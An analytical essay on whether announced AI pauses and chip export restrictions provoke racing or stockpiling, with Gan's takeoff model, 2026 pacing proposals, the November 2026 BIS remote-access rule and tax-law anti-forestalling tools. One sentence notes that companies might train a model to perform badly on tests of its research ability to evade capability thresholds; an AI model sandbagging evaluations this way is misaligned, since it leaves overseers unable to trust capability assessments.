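Some people have argued online that agreeing to pause AI at a later date would push laboratories to borrow against future earnings, hire staff, buy chips and get as far as they could before the pause began. Published warnings are narrower. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile compute to retain unmonitored AI capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data early and save it for later. Neither warning is about laboratories training models faster, so the full argument remains a conjecture.

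A laboratory benefits from racing only if it knows roughly when the limit will start, can keep what it gains, and can speed up.

If a limit takes effect on a fixed date, a laboratory can plan a training run to finish just before it. If the limit instead starts when models reach a certain capability, training faster also brings the limit forward. Racing then helps a laboratory only if it can get well past the threshold before officials act. The AI Futures Project considers this possible, warning that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, laboratories may have passed more dangerous ones.

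Under most proposed pauses, a laboratory could keep benefiting from a model it had already finished. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Under the regime his paper describes, companies could keep running existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. A laboratory that finished its model just before the pause could therefore sell the best product on the market until the pause ended.

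An unfinished training run is worth much less than a finished one, so a short notice period mainly encourages laboratories to complete runs they have already planned. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate that followed, says most people expected laboratories to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A laboratory in that position can't complete a new model within three months of an announcement, but it could use a short pause to prepare and lose almost nothing.

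### How much faster a laboratory could go

A model by the economist Li Gan offers a way to estimate how much a laboratory could speed up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows a laboratory through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The length of this period depends on how the laboratory divides its compute:

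e^(γ*T*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1)

Here *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, meaning work on stronger models, and *T* is how many months the takeoff period lasts at that share. Their normal values are *x*₀ and *T*₀. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. At ε = 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. The monthly growth rate of research capacity at a fixed share is γ. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so with ε = 0.5 research capacity doubles every 12 months, and γ is (ln 2)/12.

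In the normal case, half of compute goes to capability research (*x*₀ = 0.5) and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It and the other inputs are assumptions rather than measurements from a real laboratory.

Suppose a laboratory raises its research share to 0.75. Then (0.5/0.75)^0.5 is 0.816 and e^(γ*T*₀) is 2.83, so the right-hand side is about 2.49. Solving for *T* gives 15.8 months, so arrival comes about 2.2 months earlier. Gan uses the formula to study steady competition between laboratories, so applying it to a rush before an announced limit goes beyond the paper.

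The gain is modest because 50% more research compute raises research speed by only 22%. If speed rose in proportion to compute (ε = 1), the gain would be 3.0 months. At ε = 0.25, it would be 1.4 months.

The laboratory also has to find the extra compute. In Gan's normal case, 5% of compute goes to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Raising the research share to 75% without touching safety would cut the customers' share to 20%. A laboratory could avoid that cut by obtaining a quarter more compute and using all of it for research, if it could find the chips. With its existing compute, it could put at most 95% into capability research while protecting safety research, and it would have to stop serving customers. The takeoff period would then last 14.6 months.

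A laboratory would have to keep the higher share for nearly 16 months to gain the full 2.2 months. The same equation can be used to calculate how far ahead of its normal schedule the laboratory would be after a shorter notice period.

| Notice period | Lead with 75% of compute in research | Lead with 95% in research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 1.0 month |
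| 6 months | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 3.0 months |

These leads are the same length no matter when the notice begins during the takeoff period, but a given lead represents more progress towards the end. In the model, AI covers the second half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months, so a one-month lead could matter far more near the end than at the start.

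### What racing would be worth

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%. If only one laboratory arrived 2.2 months early, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 37%. Their chances wouldn't change if all three sped up equally.

But they would all face more danger. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at the normal speed, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. The probability rises to 81% when every laboratory puts 95% of its compute into research.

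An announced pause could also change how much a lead is worth. Being ahead when the pause begins matters more if the leader will keep its customers throughout. Gan does not model an announced limit, but does vary the value of a head start. When a head start counts twice as much, laboratories raise their research share from 50% to the 95% maximum. When it counts half as much, they cut the share to 8%, and the takeoff period lasts 29 months. A pause that freezes the ranking could therefore encourage racing, while one that lets other laboratories catch up could discourage it.

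The most common reply to the racing argument is that laboratories are already racing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. But a company that slowed alone could lose its place at the frontier. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as laboratories acting together would require.

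Announcing a limit can't add much speed if competition already pushes laboratories close to their maximum, but Gan's model does not establish that it does. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would settle on a 50% research share, which still leaves 45% of their compute that they could divert from customers. Only fear of catastrophe restrains them in the model, because customer revenue does not enter their calculations. Real laboratories also need revenue and have contracts to honour, so they may have less room to speed up than the formula implies.

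### Compute growth during a pause

A pause can also lose some of its effect without any racing beforehand, even if nobody expected it. If laboratories keep adding chips during the pause, they can do research faster when it ends. *Pause For Thought* calls this "compute overhang".

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an arrival formula to estimate that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period would delay its end by only about five months. The paper assumes that compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that started the period a year late could follow the normal research path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would make up some of the lost time.

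The table combines compute growth with a rush before a pause. It assumes that the laboratory gets three months' notice, pauses for six months, and then returns to a 50% research share.

| Case | Length of takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 months | – |
| Pause without a rush | 20.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Pause after a rush at 75% | 20.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Pause after a rush at 95% | 20.4 months | 2.4 months |

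Compute growth cuts more than three months from the six-month pause, while a rush at 75% cuts about a week. The laboratory enters the pause 0.6 months ahead, but most of that lead disappears by the end because research goes faster after the pause. Shortening the notice period would therefore solve the smaller problem. But the two problems can add up if the announcement also leads laboratories to order more chips.

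These figures assume that compute grows at the same rate whatever the government does. A long pause might lead laboratories to buy fewer chips, and then more of the delay would remain. The pause also has a benefit beyond the remaining delay, because safety research can continue during it. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

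Growing compute also makes a pause between countries harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader and secretly breaks the pause. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. The other side then has less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile for the two countries after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

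The AI Futures Project describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. It considers the problem less serious for a pause by the United States alone, which it expects could last only about a year before China caught up.

### The 2026 proposals

The proposals of 2026 differ widely in how much warning they would give. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Gan summarises the plan as an agreement between the United States and China in 2029, a pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and a restart in 2040. The six years between the agreement and the pause would be ample time for a race, unless the agreement prevented one, as the AI Futures Project intends.

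Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, which puts the number of signatories at over 1,300, points out that "pacing" could cover many different policies. The letter proposes no date or specific limit, so it doesn't give laboratories a deadline to race against.

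The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional version. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to create severe risks, and companies would have incentives to move resources elsewhere once that research crossed a threshold. Progress under this rule might still be much faster than it is today.

The AI Futures Project followed the letter with four options for the United States, which offer different rewards for acting early:

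- A temporary pause would stop companies improving their most capable models, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers. A laboratory would benefit from finishing a model first, or from saving training data to use afterwards.
- Compute minimums would reserve, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Only 5% would remain for capability research, so laboratories would want to do compute-hungry experiments beforehand.
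- A lag would allow companies to use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished nine months before the rule began could go straight to work, so even a distant start date could prompt a rush.
- A risk limit would cap each company's estimated existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. A rush would gain less if assessors counted the risk from models a company had already built.

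The compute minimums illustrate how a rush compares with a lasting limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which would bring the effective research share to 10%. If the minimums started six months into Gan's takeoff period, the arrival formula implies a delay of 8.3 months. A rush at 75% during those six months would reduce the delay to 7.5 months.

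The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose some form of pacing with little setup time, though it would work better with preparation. It is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI reaches the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its team members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, so a rule triggered by it would have a very uncertain start date.

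In September, company leaders took up proposals that had come from outside groups. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, with independent checks. The same month, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the competing laboratories, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

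On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. That also means companies have no reason to race ahead of it.

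Amodei (2026) then made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this speed limit as separate from the essay's broader principle of pacing the frontier.

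A waiting period encourages more racing if it exempts existing models. Suppose it exempts any model finished before the law takes effect. A laboratory that finishes a week before that date can use its model for research at once, while one that finishes a week after has to wait two or three months. Rushing to finish two weeks sooner would gain the second laboratory more than two months. If every model instead has to wait 60 days from the day it is finished, finishing two weeks sooner gains only two weeks.

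### Whether laboratories changed their behaviour

There is no clear evidence that laboratories sped up because of these proposals. Anthropic made agreements for compute worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Most of that period came before the July letter, and all of it before Amodei's September essay. Competition and customer demand are simpler explanations for the agreements, though the company could have been anticipating limits that nobody had yet proposed publicly.

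Measures of AI progress do not settle the question either. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August, while Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend. Even a clear acceleration in August would be little evidence of the letter's effect, since companies had probably begun training those models long before the letter appeared.

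The most direct evidence since then suggests slowing down rather than speeding up. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. But this is one company acting on its own chief executive's proposal, and the delay does not necessarily mean less research, because the company could use the same chips for other experiments.

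Laboratories may also doubt that a binding limit is coming. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. If laboratories expect no law, the lack of a visible rush in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would react to a law with a fixed start date.

A better test would track how each laboratory divides its compute between research and customers each month. If laboratories were rushing because they feared a limit, the research share should rise after a bill advanced and fall back after it failed. Developers not covered by the law would provide a comparison. The AI Futures Project has urged companies to share these figures with outside assessors but doubts they will do so voluntarily.

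### Other responses to an expected limit

A laboratory might plan a training run that stays just below a threshold instead of racing past it. Many proposals measure training by its total number of calculations, and 10²⁵ is a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that any fixed threshold will become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

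Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a training run just under a compute threshold could, a year from now, match one that needs nearly three times the threshold today. A laboratory that expects a threshold therefore has a reason to work on efficiency in advance. That may mean fewer giant training runs, but it also weakens the future limit.

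Companies can also evade capability thresholds. They might train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. If a waiting period covered only large improvements, a company could avoid it by building several slightly better models in a row.

An expected limit can also make a company invest less, as uncertain climate policy did for American firms. A laboratory might hesitate to build a huge training cluster if it could soon lose the right to train models on it. Most of the pacing proposals would weaken that effect, however, because they would let the laboratory use the same chips to serve customers. Some of the spending is also already hard to undo, since many of Anthropic's compute commitments stretch years ahead, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

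## Restrictions that take effect with little or no notice

A government can try to prevent a rush by giving little or no notice of a restriction. US officials have done this by writing privately to a single company, bringing a published deadline forward for one company, and issuing general rules that took effect within days. In November 2026 they used a general rule to restrict Chinese firms' rental of AI chips through overseas data centres. Some of those firms had started looking for extra capacity before the government announced anything.

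### Letters to one company

US export regulations allow BIS to tell a company individually that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, because the requirement starts when BIS informs the company. BIS does not have to publish the letter or warn the company's customers.

On 26 August 2022, the US government notified Nvidia of a new license requirement for sales of the A100 and the new H100 to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later and told investors that it put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales to China at risk. On 9 April 2025, the government notified Nvidia of a similar requirement for the H20, this time citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed that requirement on 15 April.

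A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can keep selling a similar chip until it gets its own letter. A letter to a listed company also rarely stays secret, because the company has to tell its shareholders about large losses. The first general chip rule came six weeks after the August 2022 letter. In between, Chinese buyers could no longer order A100s from Nvidia, but those who read its disclosure could still hurry to buy things the letter did not cover, such as chipmaking machines.

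In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave exporters until 17 November to comply, but Nvidia lost the last 25 days when government officials notified it individually that the rule already applied. Buyers had reason to conclude that they could not rely on a published deadline, and that next time they should take delivery before any announcement.

### The legal basis

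The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 law in November 2026. That law also exempts export controls from the 1946 act's provisions on judicial review, so a company has few ways to ask a court to block a sudden rule.

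Other agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies, according to a think tank that Johnson cites. BIS uses them routinely, including for the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was also an interim final rule, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, or with the rest until January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS can therefore skip prior comment whether it gives months of notice or almost none.

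### The rush of November 2026

For months, observers had expected a rule on overseas rental. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject in January. On 31 August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that the US government was considering restrictions. By 9 November, according to Downing, Nvidia was imposing its own quota, which required its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers.

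A scandal then made a rule seem imminent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies, fearing new restrictions, were seeking Nvidia capacity abroad. In The Business Times' version, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), most of them were still at an early stage. One major cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, and smaller laboratories were still considering whether to approach operators.

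Huang resigned the same day, though he has since returned. At about that time, The Information reported that the Commerce Department was finalising the rule. BIS's press release is dated Sunday 15 November, and BIS filed the text for public inspection on Monday. The rule took effect on Thursday, so companies had three or four days' official notice.

The rule has two main parts. First, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This part exempts recommendation systems like those online shops use. Second, exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use the computing. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter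 files reports.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

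| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying goods already in transit |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for centres already serving Chinese companies |

Some early reports confused these dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication. The 90 days apply only to data centres already providing significant computing to Chinese companies. These data centres must get a licence within that time to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A buyer who trusted the mistaken version would have expected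 another three months to receive new chips.

Morrison Foerster describes the 30-day period for goods in transit as conditional. The period ends on a Saturday, which is probably why AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as the following Monday, 21 December.

### How much the rush could gain

Buyers who ordered new chips on 12 November were too late to receive them before the rule took effect on 19 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. At that pace, buyers would have had to order between mid-February and late May to get chips in time. Even the report of 31 August came less than 12 weeks before the rule took effect. Waiting times may have been shorter then, but buyers who acted in November could hope to get only chips that a seller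 already had or was about to receive.

Renting is faster because the chips are already running. Suppose a Chinese company reserved 2,000 chips just before the rule took effect, in a centre that qualified for the 90 days. It could use them for 4.3 million chip-hours by 17 February, for about $33 million at October's rental price. DeepSeek needed 2.79 million chip-hours on slower H800s for V3's final training run. The reservation could have provided enough computing time for one large training run, or more if the centre later obtained a licence.

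There is little sign that many companies managed this. Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, told Bloomberg that data centres across the Asia-Pacific region had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American customers. They would have had little left to offer if Chinese firms had locked in most of the spare capacity. According to Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

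The drop was only 7%, and the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. A comparison over nearly a month could also hide a brief rise between 12 and 19 November. Jain has an interest in saying that many sellers are looking for buyers, since his company hopes to match them. Daily prices and the dates of new contracts would be better evidence of how much capacity Chinese firms secured.

The case shows that a rush can begin before any announcement, because companies reacted to a scandal and to what they guessed would follow. A week was probably too short for most of them to turn enquiries into usable computing. But the short official notice did not affect purchases firms had already made in the previous months, when a rule was likely but not imminent. Chinese internet companies had been building data centres in South-East Asia for two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center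 Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), though they also had ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

### Chips without their intended customers

After the rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. According to Stan, Jack Duhamel, who runs the online marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the rule directly caused the surge. These were offers rather than sales, and several brokers may have listed the same chips, as middlemen in Shenzhen did when they offered one another the same servers.

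Inside China, by contrast, grey-market asking prices for a B300 server rose from about $2.8 million in early November to as much as $3.4 million later in the month. An owner with no customers could earn several times the purchase price by smuggling a server into China. If many owners did this, a surprise restriction meant to reduce Chinese access would bring into China some chips that might otherwise have stayed abroad.

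A sudden rule costs a manufacturer less when it can sell the same product to other customers. Nvidia stood to lose less this time than in April 2025, when it was left with H20s that few customers outside China wanted. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was still studying the controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply.

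### Mistakes and missing comments

An agency that consults nobody outside government has fewer chances to find mistakes before a rule takes effect. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also have had less control over the text than usual. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

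The rule may contain no errors, but it leaves practical questions open. For example, the threshold covers "linked" data centres, which are sites that share work through a network as a unified whole. An operator with five small centres has to decide whether they count as one. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the main subjects companies should comment on. BIS will receive those comments up to two months after the rule took effect, which leaves it about four weeks to correct problems before the 90-day deadline.

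Operators also face uncertainty about past business. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing over a network was not subject to export controls. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that data centres could therefore legally provide remote access to customers who could not have imported the chips. But Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Operators may have to defend investments they made based on the government's advice.

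The AI Diffusion Rule shows how long such confusion can last. The rule had moved an older licence requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS took until 31 May 2026 to confirm that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). For a year, some exporters may have been unsure whether an important part of the chip controls was in force.

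A sudden rule can also be hard to sustain. BIS published its 2025 rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies as an interim final rule on 30 September. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November, less than six weeks later. A comment period might not have prevented the suspension, which came out of trade talks with China, but it would have let affected companies and governments object before the rule disrupted any business.

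### Stranded investment and strained partners

The remote-access rule was most disruptive in South-East Asia. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks. Not all of that money depends on Chinese customers, but exporters also need licences for chips going to Malaysian centres with no Chinese customers, unless an American company owns them.

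*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks had reportedly put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That total includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead once they have a licence.

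The government intended some of this disruption, because it wanted centres to stop renting chips to Chinese companies. Investors had also received warnings since at least January, so an operator that signed a Chinese tenant in October took a risk for which it could have charged more rent. Operators with other customers have a stronger complaint, because they now face licence delays for chips they never meant to rent to Chinese firms.

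Longer notice would have let investors avoid some of these losses by postponing or redesigning their projects, but it would also have given Chinese firms more time to secure capacity. A government that wants to spare investors therefore has to accept some early action by Chinese firms.

Sudden rules can also strain relations with other governments. BIS now treats five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of passing chips on, and says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on any country that tolerates evasion. Malaysia is cooperating so far. It told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan. But resistance could grow if projects in the five countries fail. Morrison Foerster notes that the United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from companies and partner governments.

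Restricting exports without notice is most practical for products that one government can control alone, as the United States can with Nvidia's chips. It is harder for chipmaking machines because restricting them requires long negotiations with allies, which gave Chinese buyers time to prepare in 2023.

### Why buyers learn to hold reserves

A buyer who expects a month's warning can keep little in storage and order more when the warning comes. After several restrictions take effect with little or no warning, the buyer may decide to hold a reserve all the time. Extending the earlier stockpiling formula shows when this is worthwhile.

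Let *q* be the yearly rate at which the buyer expects a sudden, lasting ban, so that *q* = 0.25 means one every four years on average. As before, *c* is the price of a chip, *v* the price of a substitute after a ban, and *k* the carrying cost. Keeping a chip in reserve for another year costs *kc*, whether or not a ban arrives. If one does, a chip needed *s* years later becomes worth *v*, discounted for the cost of holding it until then. Adding to the reserve pays until the expected yearly gain equals the yearly cost:

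*q*(*v*e^(−*ks*) − *c*) = *kc*

Solving for *s* gives the best size of the reserve, in years of supply:

s* = ln((*v*/*c*) / (1 + *k*/*q*)) / *k*

If the result is negative, no reserve is worth holding. The table applies the formula to AI chips, with a carrying cost of 0.4, and to parts that age half as fast.

| Expected frequency of a sudden ban | Chips, substitute costs twice as much | Chips, substitute costs 5.5 times as much | Parts, substitute costs twice as much |
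|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | None | 3 months | None |
| Once in 4 years | None | 22 months | 6 months |
| Once in 2 years | 3 months | 34 months | 21 months |

A government that imposes sudden bans often enough can end up facing larger stockpiles than one that gives a short warning, because buyers keep chips in reserve. The firm in the earlier example uses 50,000 chips a month and can obtain 100,000 extra with a month's notice. If it expects a sudden ban about once every two years and substitutes cost twice as much, it should keep about 158,000 chips in reserve, which is more than it could collect during a month's notice.

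But at $26,000 a chip, the reserve would tie up about $4.1 billion and cost about $1.6 billion a year to hold, mostly because the chips would become outdated. A government trying to slow a rival might welcome the rival's expense, particularly if the money would otherwise have gone to research.

The formula probably overestimates how many chips Chinese firms hold. Firms can only stockpile chips they are able to buy, and many of their orders since 2023 have gone unfilled. Buyers also need a smaller reserve if they expect a ban to be short, and the United States has loosened its restrictions as well as tightened them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China in January 2026.

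No one has directly measured permanent reserves, and the known examples have other possible explanations. SMIC bought more than a year's worth of spare parts in 2020, and Huawei began stockpiling components in 2018, but both faced specific threats at the time. The formula suggests that permanent reserves of spare parts are more likely than permanent reserves of AI chips, because parts keep their value longer. A researcher could look for firms whose inventories stayed high in quiet periods between rounds of controls.

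Nobody can stockpile rented computing, so repeated surprise restrictions should lose less of their effect on rentals than on chip sales. Chinese companies can still respond by relying less on foreign data centres. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and use overseas capacity mainly to run them. They would then need more chips in China and have more reason to stockpile before the next restriction on sales.

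Buyers may have more warning of that restriction than they had in November. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress want to add several export controls to the annual defence bill. Congress debates bills in public, so buyers can follow the text and judge its chances long before it becomes law.

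## Cut-off dates, interim limits and phased schedules

Some restrictions cannot take effect without warning, because they need a public vote or the agreement of allies, or because companies need time to hire auditors or set up safety tests. Officials can still reduce what buyers gain by acting early, and most of the tools for doing so come from tax, planning and environmental law.

### A cut-off on the announcement date

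A rule can take effect six months after it is announced but exempt only what people did before the announcement. This gives everyone time to adapt without letting them use that time to gain an exemption. The EU's AI Act still leaves time to gain an exemption for high-risk systems, because its cut-off dates are one to two years away.

On 29 July 2024 the British government announced that private school fees would carry 20% value added tax from January 2025. To stop parents avoiding the tax by paying years of fees in advance, the law taxed any payment made after 28 July for terms starting in January or later. Tax Adviser's *Private school fees* calls this reasonable, because parents who could afford a lump sum would otherwise have had a big advantage.

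But the Labour party had promised the tax before it won that month's election. Tax Policy Associates (2024) predicted in May that a cut-off at the announcement date would miss parents who had already paid. According to Withers' *VAT and school fees*, schools are thought to have taken many advance payments over the previous couple of years, some covering many years of education. The government proposed no law aimed directly at these payments, although Withers warned that some might still be taxable. By the stockpiling formula, a parent who was certain of the tax and could otherwise earn 5% a year on savings could gain by paying about three and a half years ahead.

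An earlier cut-off would have caught these parents, but it would have changed the tax on payments they had already made. In HM Treasury's *Tackling tax avoidance*, published with the 2011 budget, the British government promised that tax changes taking effect before their announcement would be "wholly exceptional". Taxation's *Protocol tackles unexpected tax changes* (2012) reprints the commitment. Tax Journal's *Retrospective tax legislation* warns that even occasional exceptions could harm the country's reputation as a place to do business.

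The May 2020 US rule against Huawei allowed TSMC to finish only the chips already in production when the rule was announced. A manufacturer records when it starts each chip. Order dates are a weaker test, because a buyer who expects a cut-off can order far more than it needs and try to cancel the rest later. Requiring full payment before the cut-off would make such orders more expensive.

### Purchase limits during the notice period

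British tobacco duty often rises at 6pm on the day the government announces the new rate, as it did in November 2023, according to *Rates and allowances for Tobacco Products Duty* from HMRC, the UK tax authority. But manufacturers expect a rise in most years. They owe duty when they release cigarettes for sale in the UK, so they can save money by releasing extra stock before the budget, which HMRC calls forestalling.

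HMRC responds by limiting how much each company can release. The *Tobacco Products Duty Act 1979*, as amended in 2015, lets it do so for up to three months whenever it considers that a rate change "may be made", even if the government hasn't decided on one.

In 2024 the limits ran from 1 September to an assumed duty rise on 30 October. HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c* allowed each company to release cigarettes at 90% of its average daily rate over the year to June, with no more than 60% of the total in any calendar month. A company that normally released a million cigarettes a day could therefore release 54 million over the 60 days, with at most 32.4 million in October. The penalty for exceeding the limits was twice the lost duty, or one and a half times if the company admitted the breach before the period ended.

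The monthly limit fixes a flaw in the earlier quotas. In HMRC's *Tobacco duty anti-forestalling restrictions*, officials judged that 13 years of limits had kept forestalling under control, but manufacturers had been staying within their quotas while releasing much of their stock in March, just before the budget. Without a monthly limit, the company in the example could have released all 54 million cigarettes in October. The government's explanatory note, *Section 56* (2015), describes the monthly limits and penalties it introduced in response. HMRC was assessing its own policy, so its judgment that the limits worked is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be.

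A three-month limit on purchases is probably long enough for tobacco. With the 24% yearly carrying cost that Carreras-Valle and Lee assumed for American importers, a 5% price rise justifies buying only about two and a half months ahead. If a chip ban is certain to happen and would double a buyer's costs, it justifies buying 1.7 years ahead. A limit on chip purchases would therefore have to run from when buyers first had reason to expect a ban until it took effect.

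BIS could set such limits through export licences, allowing each buyer roughly its usual monthly quantity. Buyers might try to get around them by ordering through several intermediaries, each with its own allowance. Companies with little purchasing history would need separate treatment, just as HMRC considers recent tobacco importers case by case.

### Temporary freezes while officials write a rule

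In 1980 California and Nevada agreed, with Congress's approval, to write a stricter plan for the land around Lake Tahoe, where development was making the water less clear. Their legislatures found that building had to stop temporarily, or it might use up the area's capacity for development before the plan was ready. The regional planning agency then banned nearly all construction on much of the most sensitive land for 32 months.

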